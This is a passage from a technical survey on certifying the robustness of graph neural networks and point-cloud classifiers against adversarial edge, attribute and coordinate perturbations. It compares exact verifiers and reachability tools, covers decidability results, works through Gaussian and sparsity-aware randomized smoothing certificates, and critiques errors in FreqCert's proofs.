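| Cora | Sum | One | 99.8% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Cora | Sum | All | 99.9% | 75.0% | – |
| Cora | Maximum | All | 99.8% | 65.5% | – |
| Cora | Mean | All | 100% | 69.0% | – |
| MUTAG | Sum | One | 100% | – | 42.4% |
| ENZYMES | Sum | One | 94.0% | – | 18.7% |

RobLight was also much faster on the instances it solved. On Cora with sum aggregation and all rival classes, it took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 23 seconds for GNNEV. Maximum aggregation was the slowest for both tools on Cora, at 0.4 seconds for RobLight and 94 seconds for GNNEV. RobLight cannot multiply before taking a maximum, and Gurobi seems to handle its own encoding of maxima poorly.

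The order of the other two tools is less certain. SCIP-MPNN solved more of Cora than GNNEV in this comparison, but GNNEV was ahead with three layers in the earlier one. The earlier comparison ran SCIP-MPNN's encoding on Gurobi, while this one used SCIP because Lu and colleagues considered the Gurobi version unreliable.

With all rival classes considered, RobLight solved 3,556 of 3,600 ENZYMES instances, but only 160 of the answers were proofs of robustness, so a high share of solved instances does not mean that the networks are robust. RobLight can also find attacks more easily than it can prove robustness, because its first test often finds an attack quickly, while a proof has to cover every branch.

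RobLight can also find the exact certified radius. On Cora with sum aggregation, a single deletion could change the prediction at 580 of the 2,708 nodes. Another 1,447 were robust to any number of deletions, but this is a weak test for many nodes because the average node has only two incoming edges. The search timed out at 17 nodes.

Liu and colleagues found that mean aggregation was the most vulnerable type in their three-layer networks, but the four-layer results do not repeat this pattern. On Cora, RobLight proved robustness in 63% of instances with either sum or mean aggregation and in 66% with max aggregation. The choice of aggregation may therefore matter less than how a particular network was trained.

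Mixed-integer methods keep two advantages over RobLight. GNNEV can cover attribute and edge changes together, while RobLight covers only edges. As Liu and colleagues point out, mixed-integer methods can also record a proof for an independent program to check, which RobLight does not do. None of the tools is close to handling large networks. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results beyond four layers with 32 features each.

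### Reachability tools for uncertain attributes

CORA and GNNV instead enclose all the outputs that a set of inputs can produce. They are sound but not complete, because the enclosure may include outputs that no allowed input can produce. Ladner and colleagues extended CORA to GCNs in 2025. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets whose points are polynomials in a few bounded variables, and covers changes to node attributes and some changes to the graph.

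Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, describe GNNV, which represents the possible attribute matrices as

$$X = X_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i B_i,$$

where the numbers $\alpha_i$ satisfy linear constraints. On a fixed graph, message passing and weight matrices are linear, so GNNV applies them exactly to $X_0$ and each $B_i$. Only the ReLUs need a relaxation. GNNV also supports networks with numerical features on the edges, such as the conductance of a power line.

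GNNV bounds the perturbation of each feature separately, so its budget is neither l0 nor l2. It leaves structural changes to future work and therefore provides no certificate against added or deleted edges.

| Dataset | Largest change per feature | Certified by CORA | Certified by GNNV | Time per graph, CORA | Time per graph, GNNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 0.005 | 37 of 81 | 45 of 81 | 0.16 s | 8.0 s |
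| ENZYMES | 0.01 | 3 of 81 | 9 of 81 | 0.18 s | 24.7 s |
| PROTEINS | 0.01 | 148 of 167 | 152 of 167 | 0.12 s | 4.0 s |
| PROTEINS | 0.02 | 124 of 167 | 139 of 167 | 0.14 s | 16.5 s |

Tumlin and colleagues attribute GNNV's higher numbers to tighter relaxations, but there may be another reason. In their description, all nodes share a single variable $\alpha_i$ for each feature. With a limit of 0.01, the perturbation set then includes raising a feature by 0.01 at every node, but not raising it at one node and lowering it at another. A score equal to the difference between two nodes' values of that feature would appear constant, although independent changes could move it by 0.02. If the program follows this description, GNNV covers a smaller set than stated, and its results do not certify robustness to independent changes at each node.

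### Which questions an algorithm can decide

All of these tools check a given graph and its variants. A broader question is whether there is any graph on which a network produces a certain output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can always answer this question for networks that classify whole graphs. The result assumes sum aggregation, ReLU layers, graphs of unlimited size, enough edges per node and sufficiently expressive node labels. It also applies to checking whether all graphs in such an unlimited class receive the same label.

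The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. An instance is a list of word pairs, such as (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb). The task is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, spells the same word in its first and second components. In this example, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution because both components spell aabbaaabb. Sälzer and Lange encode a solution as a graph with one node per letter, and construct a network that outputs 0 exactly on graphs that encode a valid solution. An algorithm that could decide whether the network ever outputs 0 would therefore solve Post's problem. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, so the proof needs graphs of unlimited size.

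For node classification, the question becomes decidable if every node has degree at most $d$, even when the graph can have any number of nodes. The output of a $K$-layer network at a target node depends only on nodes within $K$ steps, so any graph can be replaced by a tree of depth $K$ that gives the target the same output. Only finitely many shapes of such trees have degree at most $d$. With $d=3$ and $K=2$, for example, the tree has at most ten nodes. For each shape, the network can be written as an ordinary ReLU network, and existing algorithms can decide whether any allowed node labels produce the output in question.

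The limit on the degree matters because a node linked to all others can collect information from the entire graph, and the problem becomes undecidable again if the specification can require such a node. Sälzer and Lange left some questions open between these cases. Liu et al. cite later proofs by Benedikt et al. and Nunn et al. that certain questions about all graphs are decidable, and PSPACE-complete, for networks with a capped ReLU, rational or integer weights, and binary attributes.

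A program can check robustness exactly for one graph with a finite edge budget, even though verification over all graphs is undecidable. The attacker can produce only finitely many graphs, so the program could run the network on each one and compare the labels. If attributes can also vary within ranges, checking each graph becomes a decidable problem about an ordinary ReLU network.

The number of graphs is still a practical obstacle. An undirected graph with 18 nodes has 153 possible edges, so a budget of five edge flips allows about 677 million graphs, and a budget of ten allows more than $10^{15}$. Lu and colleagues proved that checking robustness to edge changes is coNP-complete, even for one fixed two-layer network with sum or mean aggregation, so probably no algorithm is efficient in every case.

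The proof for sums starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of positive numbers add up to a given target. Suppose a node has neighbours with the values 3, 5, 6 and −8, and the network changes its prediction only if the remaining values add up to 0. The attacker may delete up to three of the four edges. Deleting the edge to 6 succeeds, because $3+5=8$. An attack exists exactly when some of the positive numbers add up to 8, so a verifier that was fast on every graph would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

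## Gaussian noise and l2 certificates for point clouds

Gaussian smoothing provides l2 certificates for any network, including DGCNN, which layer-by-layer verifiers cannot handle. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of a cloud and returns the label the network is most likely to assign to the noisy copy. The certified radius limits the l2 norm of the perturbation over all points together.

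### The worst-case base classifier

Suppose the smoothed classifier predicts "chair" for a cloud $X$, and let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy "chair". An attacker changes the cloud to $X+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has length $d$. The noisy copies then scatter around $X+\Delta$, and the probability changes to $p'$. The prediction stays the same as long as $p' > 1/2$. The proof uses no information about the base classifier except $p$, so it must use the smallest $p'$ that any classifier with this $p$ could have.

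A base classifier divides all possible clouds into those that it labels "chair" and the rest. Each cloud $Z$ in the chair region contributes to $p$ according to its density under the noise around $X$, and to $p'$ according to its density under the noise around $X+\Delta$. The ratio of the second density to the first is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\langle \Delta,\, Z-X\rangle}{\sigma^2} - \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

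where the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The ratio grows as $Z$ moves away from $X$ in the direction of $\Delta$. The worst-case chair region consists of the clouds with the lowest ratios, because they add the least to $p'$ for what they add to $p$. These clouds form a half-space $H$, bounded by a plane perpendicular to $\Delta$.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. To prove it, let $k$ be the ratio on the boundary of $H$, and let $S$ be any other chair region with probability at least $p$ around $X$. Replacing $S$ by $H$ removes clouds with ratios of at least $k$ and adds clouds with ratios of at most $k$. The added part is no more probable than the removed part around $X$, and its ratios are no larger, so it is also no more probable around $X+\Delta$. Therefore $H$ gives the smallest $p'$.

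Along the direction of $\Delta$, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $H$ to have probability $p$, its boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $X$. The attack brings the centre of the noise closer to the boundary by $d$, which gives

$$p' \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big).$$

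The right-hand side exceeds $1/2$ exactly when $d$ is less than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the probability $q$ of the second most likely label is also known, the radius becomes $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q))$.

With $\sigma=0.2$ and $p=0.9$, for example, the radius is 0.256. A change of length 0.2 keeps the probability at 0.61 or higher, but a change of length 0.3 could lower it to 0.41. The noise is much longer than the radius, typically $0.2\sqrt{3072}$, or about 11, in a cloud of 1,024 points. The proof depends only on the noise component along $\Delta$, which has a standard deviation of 0.2 regardless of the number of points.

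### Sampling and the chance of a wrong certificate

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent label. They then classify a larger batch of $N$ new copies and count the number $k$ that receive this label. The second batch has to be new because the label may have been the most frequent in the first batch partly by chance.

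The count gives a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on $p$, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. It is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\,\underline{p}^{\,j}(1-\underline{p})^{N-j} = \alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of $k$ or more hits if the true probability were $\underline{p}$. For any true $p$, the bound exceeds $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The procedure returns the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ if $\underline{p}$ is above $1/2$ and abstains otherwise.

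Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. With $k=N$ the equation becomes $\underline{p}^N=\alpha$, so $\underline{p}=\alpha^{1/N}$. The table shows the resulting ceilings for $\alpha=0.001$.

| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ would take about 218,000 samples that all receive the same label. The same number of samples would not certify a larger radius even for a network that labels every possible cloud "chair", whose prediction no attack can change.

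The error probability $\alpha$ applies to each cloud separately, so with $\alpha = 0.001$, up to 2.5 certificates on the 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40 can be wrong on average. The actual number is probably lower, because a bound that is slightly too high leads to a wrong certificate only if the network is also close to the worst case.

The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses exact probabilities, but a user has to predict from a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure therefore abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples per image and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the ideal label but may be able to lower its probability to just above $1/2$, making the procedure abstain most of the time.

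### Smoothed PointNet and DGCNN

Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, state the certificate for matrices of coordinates and apply it to rotation-invariant versions of PointNet and DGCNN. A year later, Schuchardt and colleagues smoothed the standard versions of both networks and tested them on ModelNet40. At a noise level of 0.05, PointNet was 88% accurate and DGCNN 90.4%, and their certified accuracy was almost the same at most radii. At 0.2, both were still more than 80% accurate, and DGCNN had clearly higher certified accuracy. At 0.25, accuracy fell to 75.5% for PointNet and 79.9% for DGCNN, and DGCNN's certified accuracy was up to 6.3 percentage points higher.

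The largest certified radius was 0.8, at a noise level of 0.25. This is 3.2 times the noise level, which is the maximum in the table for 10,000 samples that are all classified the same way, so the number of samples may have set this limit rather than the networks. The coordinate matrices in Schuchardt and Günnemann's ModelNet40 test set have an average Frobenius norm of 19.17, so a radius of 0.8 is about 4% of the average norm. If a perturbation of this size is spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point moves by 0.025.

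Schuchardt and colleagues conclude from 3DVerifier's larger average radius, 0.959, that specialised verifiers are worth developing for more architectures. That radius is weak evidence, because the printed bound for max pooling is unsound and the radius is for an ordinary network rather than a smoothed one. With average pooling, Mu and colleagues certified a radius of 0.0471, which a smoothed classifier with noise of standard deviation 0.2 exceeds when $p$ is above 59.3%.

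### Why these radii do not cover replaced points

An l2 radius $R$ covers $\lfloor R^2/\lambda^2 \rfloor$ freely moved points, where $\lambda$ is the longest possible move. Liu and colleagues apply this conversion to ModelNet40 clouds in a cube from −1 to 1, where $\lambda$ is the diagonal $2\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.46. They smooth with noise 0.5, 10,000 samples and $\alpha=0.0001$. A unanimous vote then gives

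$$R = 0.5\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.0001^{1/10{,}000}\big) \approx 1.56,$$

and $1.56^2/12$ is about 0.2. The certificate therefore does not cover even one freely moved point, whatever the network. Taking the position of each point into account would not help, because every position in the cube is at least $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, from the farthest corner.

Taking more samples is impractical, since certifying a single point would require about 4.3 trillion unanimous ones. With 10,000 samples, the noise level would have to be at least 1.11, more than half the width of the cube, which would make the shape unrecognisable. If the clouds instead fit into a sphere of radius 1, a point can move by at most 2, and certifying one point at noise 0.5 would require 291,000 unanimous samples. Certifying 30 points would require more than $10^{106}$.

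Liu and colleagues report that smoothing certifies 0% of clouds against 30 modified points. This result follows from the conversion and would be the same for a perfect classifier. PointGuard avoids the conversion by voting over random subsets of points.

### FreqCert

Zhou and colleagues published FreqCert in November 2025 as an alternative to smoothing for defending against l2 attacks. It divides a cloud into overlapping slices that group points by graph frequency instead of position, classifies each slice with the same network and takes a majority vote.

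To define frequencies, FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives an edge of length $\ell$ the weight $e^{-\ell^2}$. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$, where $W$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their sums at each point. Each eigenvector of $L$ has one entry per point, and these entries change more quickly from neighbour to neighbour when the eigenvalue (the frequency) is larger. FreqCert keeps the $K=128$ eigenvectors with the lowest frequencies and numbers them 0 to 127. The dominant frequency $\nu_i$ of point $i$ is the number of whichever of these eigenvectors has the largest squared entry at that point.

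FreqCert then divides the frequencies into $m=32$ bands with centres at 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 126. For each band, it draws 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency is close to the centre. The certificate relies on the margins

$$g_i = \min_b |\nu_i - \mu_b|,$$

where $\mu_b$ is the centre of band $b$, and on the gap $\Delta\lambda$ between eigenvalues at index $K$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest number of slices in which a point can appear, and let $t=\lfloor 15/\kappa \rfloor$, where 15 is the largest number of slices short of half. The two theorems certify total displacements below

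$$R_1 = \frac{g_{\min}\,\Delta\lambda}{4\sqrt{K}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_2 = \frac{\Delta\lambda\sqrt{K}}{8}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t+1} g_{(i)}^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $g_{(1)}\le g_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the sorted margins. Below $R_1$, no slice is supposed to change its prediction. Below $R_2$, at most $t$ points are supposed to change their dominant frequency, which would leave the majority intact.

On ModelNet40, Zhou and colleagues report nonzero certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.12, compared with 0.02 for Gaussian smoothing. Slices of only 32 points extended the range to 0.14 but lowered certified accuracy at small radii. Switching from PointNet to DGCNN typically changed the results by less than two percentage points. Under a known attack with a total displacement of 1.25, FreqCert with PointNet was 78.9% accurate, compared with 74.8% for DUP-Net.

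### The missing step in the proof

The proof of the first theorem is meant to show that small movements leave every dominant frequency unchanged, so that each slice keeps the same points. The conclusion that the prediction stays the same does not follow, because the points in each slice have still moved and the network's output may depend on their positions.

One counterexample is a base classifier that returns "chair" if the slice has exactly the original coordinates and "table" otherwise. If the attacker moves every point by a millionth, all 32 votes change from "chair" to "table", although no point changes slice. The theorems make no assumption that would exclude this classifier. Neither formula contains any property of the classifier, so a cloud would have the same certified radius for every network, trained or not.

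Voting works against an attacker who replaces a few points because any slice of the cloud without a replaced point is unchanged, and so is its vote. An l2 attacker can move all points slightly and affect every slice at once. A valid proof would then need a bound on how the network responds to movement within a slice, obtained for example through layer-by-layer verification or added noise.

The second theorem also leaves out the vote count. It allows 15 slices to change, which is safe only if the original vote was nearly unanimous. If the vote was 17 to 15, two changed votes would reverse it.

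### Errors in the bound on slice membership

The claim that points keep their slices has problems of its own.

FreqCert's proof treats the eigenvectors of the Fourier basis as fixed, but the algorithm has to compute them from the attacked cloud, whose edge weights and neighbour lists may differ. A small change to a matrix can rotate its eigenvectors sharply when their eigenvalues are close together. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 1 and 1.001 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the zeros to 0.01 rotates both eigenvectors by about 44°. The gap $\Delta\lambda$ does not prevent this, because it only separates the retained frequencies from the discarded ones. The proof also measures a point's energy by multiplying an eigenvector, which has one entry per point, by the point's three coordinates. That product is undefined, and the algorithm uses a different quantity.

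The proof requires the dominant frequency's energy to exceed that of every other frequency by at least $g_i\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt{K})$. It refers to a "discrete derivative approximation" and a theorem about eigenvalues, but neither rules out two frequencies having nearly equal energy. If the two highest energies are equal, the gap is zero however large $g_i$ is.

For a movement of length $x$, the proof bounds the change in energy by $2x+x^2$. It then uses the claim that $2x+x^2 < x/2$ when $x<1/4$, which is false for every positive $x$. At $x=0.1$, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.05.

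The radius in the second theorem has the wrong factor. A point is supposed to keep its frequency if it moves by less than $g_i\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt{K})$. Summing the squares of these thresholds gives a total radius with $\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt{K})$ in front of the sum, but the theorem has $\Delta\lambda\sqrt{K}/8$, which is $K/2$, or 64, times as large. The appendix equates the two expressions, but they are equal only for $K=2$. The error also makes the theorems contradict each other. Every point has a positive chance of entering every slice, so $\kappa$, taken literally, is 32, and $t$ is 0. Both theorems then allow no change of frequency, yet the second allows 64 times as much movement as the first, whose radius Zhou and colleagues call tight.

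The definition gives a margin of 0 to a point whose dominant frequency lies exactly at the centre of a band, although such a point should be the safest. Of the 128 frequencies, 32 are band centres. One such point makes $R_1$ zero, and 16 are enough to make $R_2$ zero. If the dominant frequencies of 1,024 points were spread evenly, about 256 would have a margin of 0. The reported radii must therefore come from a very uneven spread or from a different formula. The text around the definition describes the distance to the centres of *other* bands, which would give positive margins.

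Correcting these errors would at best give a bound on slice membership, which is not a robustness certificate. FreqCert's reported certified accuracies are therefore not lower bounds on its accuracy under attack. The errors don't affect its results against known attacks, but those results are only upper bounds on that accuracy.

### Smoothing as a baseline for FreqCert

Gaussian smoothing can certify point cloud classifiers against l2 attacks, although Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing does not apply to point clouds. They object that it requires a fixed input size, but an l2 attack does not change the number of points. They also object that small movements can change neighbour lists or trigger the removal of outliers. This does not invalidate the certificate, because the Neyman–Pearson argument holds for any base classifier, including one that removes outliers and rebuilds neighbour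 graphs for each noisy copy.

FreqCert was also not the first l2 framework for point clouds, although its designers believed it was. Liu and colleagues had used Gaussian smoothing as a baseline in 2021. In 2022, Schuchardt and Günnemann used it to certify point cloud networks, and Mu and colleagues published l2 radii for PointNet.

The smoothing baseline in the FreqCert experiments was unusually weak. With noise 0.5, a radius below 0.02 means that the lower bound on $p$ is below 51.6%, so the network rarely recognised noisy clouds consistently. The noise level alone does not explain this, since Liu and colleagues chose the same level to match PointGuard's accuracy without an attack. A more likely reason is that the baseline's classifier was not trained on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues train theirs this way, but the FreqCert paper does not mention it. With noise of only 0.05, at which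 Schuchardt and colleagues measured about 90% accuracy for DGCNN, 10,000 unanimous samples at $\alpha=0.001$ give a radius of 0.16, which is already larger than any radius in FreqCert's main experiment.

### The cost in forward passes

Each noisy copy takes one forward pass, a complete run of the network. With 10,000 samples per cloud, certifying the ModelNet40 test set takes about 25 million passes. For images, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Smaller radii need far fewer samples. At noise 0.2, 100 unanimous samples certify a radius of 0.30, compared with 0.64 for 10,000. Predictions without a certificate also need fewer samples, and an ImageNet prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

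Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose replacing most of the sampling with a cheap test called ProxC. It approves a prediction if the network's score for the predicted label on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and count those that the cheap test approves but the full certificate rejects. With $n$ calibration inputs, they choose the lowest threshold for which

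$$\frac{1 + \text{number of such inputs}}{n+1} \;\le\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false approvals and $r$ is the attacker's l2 budget. The right-hand side is the same Neyman–Pearson bound, now applied to the approvals. For $\alpha=5\%$, $r=0.14$ and $\sigma=0.5$, it is 2.7%, so an attacker can raise a false approval rate of 2.7% to at most 5%.

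On ImageNet, with these values, ProxC reduced the number of passes per image from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the label. It approved 56% of predictions, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Running the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects a prediction raised the share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes per image. The gap between ProxC and full smoothing is wider at larger radii. At $r=0.5$, ProxC approved 29%, compared with 55% for full smoothing. At $r=0.75$, the right-hand side is only 0.08%, so no threshold can satisfy the inequality with 500 calibration inputs, since the left-hand side is at least 0.2%.

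ProxC's guarantee is weaker than a certificate because approval does not prove that an individual input is robust. On average over future inputs, at most 5% are both approved and vulnerable to attack, but the rate can be higher for particular classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The Gaussian bound is the same for point coordinates, so the method should also apply to point clouds if the calibration clouds come from the same distribution as the clean clouds in use.

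## Random edge and attribute flips and l0 certificates for graphs

Edges and binary attributes are either present or absent, so smoothing for graphs flips them at random, deleting some and adding others, instead of using Gaussian noise. As with Gaussian noise, the certificate applies to a base network of any architecture.

### Why equal flip probabilities fail on sparse graphs

The simplest noise flips every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability. Wang, Jia and colleagues derived a certificate for this case in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2021, first posted in 2020). Real graphs contain few of their possible edges, so almost every flip adds an edge. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that on Cora-ML, where the average node has 6 real edges, a flip probability of only 0.01 adds about 28 random edges per node.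 Fewer than one in five of the edges the network receives are then real.

A lower flip probability would preserve the graph but certify very little. Suppose the flip probability is 0.01 and an attacker flips three entries. The noise flips the same three entries of the clean graph about once in a million samples. The base network might give a different label only in those cases, which would hardly affect the vote on the clean graph. But on the attacked graph, the noise leaves those entries unchanged 97% of the time, so the different label would win. Ruling this out requires the original label to receive more than 99.99994% of the vote on the clean graph. Even a million noisy graphs that all receive the same label cannot establish this at an error probability of 1%, so with that many samples, this noise certifies at most two flips, however good the network is.

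Wang and colleagues use far more noise, with a default flip probability of 0.3, but apply it to a smaller part of the graph. In their node classification experiments, the attacker can change only the target node's connections, which form one row of the adjacency matrix. On Cora, this noise gives the target about 800 random neighbours. The smoothed GCN had a certified accuracy of 55% for 5 flips, 50% for 10 and 49% for 15. These certificates do not cover flips elsewhere in the graph, including those at the target's neighbours.

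With a flip probability of 0.5, certified accuracy did not fall as the budget grew. At this probability the noisy edges are purely random, so they carry no information and the prediction depends on the node features. A classifier with such a flat curve may be robust to edge changes only because it makes little use of the edges.

### Separate probabilities for adding and deleting

Bojchevski and colleagues use what they call sparsity-aware noise, which turns a 1 into a 0 with probability $p_-$ and a 0 into a 1 with probability $p_+$, so it can delete many edges while adding only a few. In one experiment on Cora-ML, they set $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$ for the edges. This deletes about 3,200 of the 7,981 edges and adds about 80.

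The certificate compares the noisy versions of a clean graph with those of an attacked graph. Suppose the attacker has made $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions. In all other entries the two graphs agree, and the noise acts on them in the same way, so these entries cancel out. Let $q$ be the number of the $r_a+r_d$ changed entries that the noise flips when it starts from the clean graph. A given noisy graph is then more likely to arise from the clean graph than from the attacked one by the factor

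$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q}.$$

This factor depends only on $q$, so the possible noisy graphs fall into $r_a+r_d+1$ regions of constant likelihood ratio. The probability of each region is the Poisson-binomial probability of exactly $q$ successes in $r_a+r_d$ independent trials, where $r_a$ trials have success probability $p_+$ and $r_d$ have success probability $p_-$.

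For example, let $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, and let the attacker add one word to the attributes of a paper and delete another. There are three regions:

| The two words in the noisy input | $q$ | Probability from the clean input | Probability from the attacked input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the clean input | 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| Both present or both absent | 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
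| As in the attacked input | 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 1/66 |

The worst-case base classifier assigns the predicted label to the noisy inputs whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor. A greedy procedure finds this classifier by adding regions in decreasing order of the ratio of clean to perturbed probability, until their total clean probability reaches the predicted label's clean vote share. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument again, with a list of regions in place of a half-space.

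If the clean vote is 0.9, the first region takes 0.396 of it but contributes only 0.006 after the attack. The remaining 0.504 fits into the second region and contributes the same amount after the attack. The vote after the attack is therefore at least 0.51, which certifies the prediction for this budget. With both flip probabilities at 0.01, certifying the prediction against the same attack would require a clean vote above 0.9999.

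The number of regions does not depend on the size of the graph. When $p_++p_-<1$, the ratio falls as $q$ rises, so the procedure does not have to sort the regions. Wang and colleagues divide the space into $2n+1$ regions for a vector of $n$ entries, but for $k$ flips only $k+1$ of these are nonempty. These are the same regions that the sparsity-aware certificate uses when its two probabilities are equal, so the two certificates then agree.

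Wang and colleagues also proved that their certificate is tight. With unequal flip probabilities, requiring the vote to stay above one half gives a tight certificate for two classes. For more classes, Bojchevski and colleagues also use an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely label, and certify a prediction if its label stays more likely than the second. This version certified slightly more nodes at small budgets but fewer at large ones.

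Edges and attributes can have their own flip probabilities and budgets. The procedure then combines each edge region with each attribute region to form a joint region, and multiplies their probabilities.

### Why deletions are easier to certify than insertions

Suppose the noise only deletes edges, each with probability 0.8. There are two possible labels, and the predicted one has a clean vote of 0.99.

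If the attacker inserts $r$ edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability $0.8^r$. The result is an ordinary noisy copy of the clean graph, which receives the predicted label with probability 0.99. If at least one inserted edge survives, however, the noisy graph could never have arisen from the clean graph. The clean vote then gives no information about its label, and the proof has to assume the wrong one. The vote after the attack is therefore at least

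$$0.99 \times 0.8^r.$$

This is 0.507 for three insertions and 0.406 for four, so the certificate covers three.

Deletions are different, because every noisy copy of the attacked graph can also arise from the clean graph. This happens when the noise deletes the same $r$ edges as the attacker, which has probability $0.8^r$. Only 1% of the clean graph's noisy copies receive the wrong label. In the worst case, all of them are copies without those $r$ edges, and the vote after the attack is still at least

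$$1 - \frac{0.01}{0.8^r}.$$

This is 0.556 for 17 deletions and 0.445 for 18, so the certificate covers 17.

A more consistent network would raise only the number of certified deletions. With a million unanimous samples and an error probability of 1%, the certificate covers 51 deletions. It still covers only three insertions, because with four the guaranteed vote is at most $0.8^4$, which is below one half, even if the clean vote is 1.

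The experiments of Bojchevski and colleagues with a GCN on Cora-ML show the same asymmetry. The table gives the average certified number of attribute changes when the attacker only deletes or only inserts attributes.

| Noise | Certified deletions | Certified insertions |
|---|---|---|
| $p_-=0.1$, $p_+=0.1$ | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| $p_-=0.6$, $p_+=0.01$ | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0.01$ | 12.65 | 4.94 |
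| $p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0$ | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The last row uses the noise of the worked example, and its 2.14 certified insertions are close to the limit of three. Adding a few random words removes this limit, because an inserted word can then also come from the noise. With a clean vote of 0.99, setting $p_+=0.01$ would raise the certified insertions from 3 to 7 and the certified deletions from 17 to 18. In the experiment, however, certified deletions fell from 18.66 to 12.65, presumably because the random words made the votes less consistent. A paper in Cora-ML has about 51 of the 2,879 possible words. This noise deletes about 40 of them and adds about 28 others.

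Edges are harder to certify than attributes, and edge insertions are the hardest case. Most nodes have so few neighbours that a handful of new edges to nodes of another class can change the prediction. Noise also does more damage when it adds edges than when it adds words, as with the 28 random edges per node.

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) smoothed a GCN on Cora-ML by deleting each edge with probability 0.8. The smoothed model was 78.1% accurate without an attack, and its certified accuracy was 65.1% for 5 edge deletions and 48.8% for 20. The same noise cannot certify any network against more than three edge insertions. Certifying 20 insertions with deletion-only noise would require a deletion probability above 0.965.

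Deletion certificates are less useful, since attackers usually prefer to add edges, but Bojchevski and colleagues point out another use for them. An attacker may already have added a few edges to the observed graph. The unknown clean graph is then a few deletions away, and a certificate for that many deletions proves that the classifier would give the same label on the clean graph. This argument holds only if the attacker did not influence training.

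The same experiments compared smoothing with the deterministic certificates for ordinary networks. On Cora-ML, smoothing certified slightly more nodes for a GCN than the dual bound did for an ordinary GCN when the attacker deleted attributes, and fewer when the attacker added them. For edge deletions, in a sample of 50 nodes, smoothing a PageRank-based network certified many more than the linear programme for global budgets did. Since smoothing changes the classifier, these results do not show which proof is tighter.

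A graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was more robust to attribute changes than a GCN. A network that averages its predictions with PageRank weights was the most robust to edge changes. Certification took about half a second per node on Cora-ML, nearly all of it on classifying a million noisy graphs.

### Adding noise to a random selection of nodes

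These methods add noise to the whole graph, even if the attacker controls only one or two nodes. Scholten and colleagues developed hierarchical smoothing to defend against such attackers. It selects each node independently with probability $p$, then adds noise only to the selected nodes' features. An extra column in the attribute matrix marks the selected nodes, and the base network may use or ignore it.

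Suppose the attacker changes the features of $r$ nodes. The selection includes all of them with probability $p^r$ and misses at least one with probability $\Delta = 1-p^r$. A missed node keeps its original features and has no mark, so a sample from the clean graph that misses a changed node cannot arise from the attacked graph. In the worst case, all of these samples count toward the clean vote $p_A$ and are lost after the attack. Among the other samples, the predicted label then has a vote of

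$$\frac{p_A-\Delta}{1-\Delta}.$$

In these samples the noise covers every changed node, so the ordinary certificate for that type of noise applies. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is robust to any change at $r$ nodes with a total l2 length below

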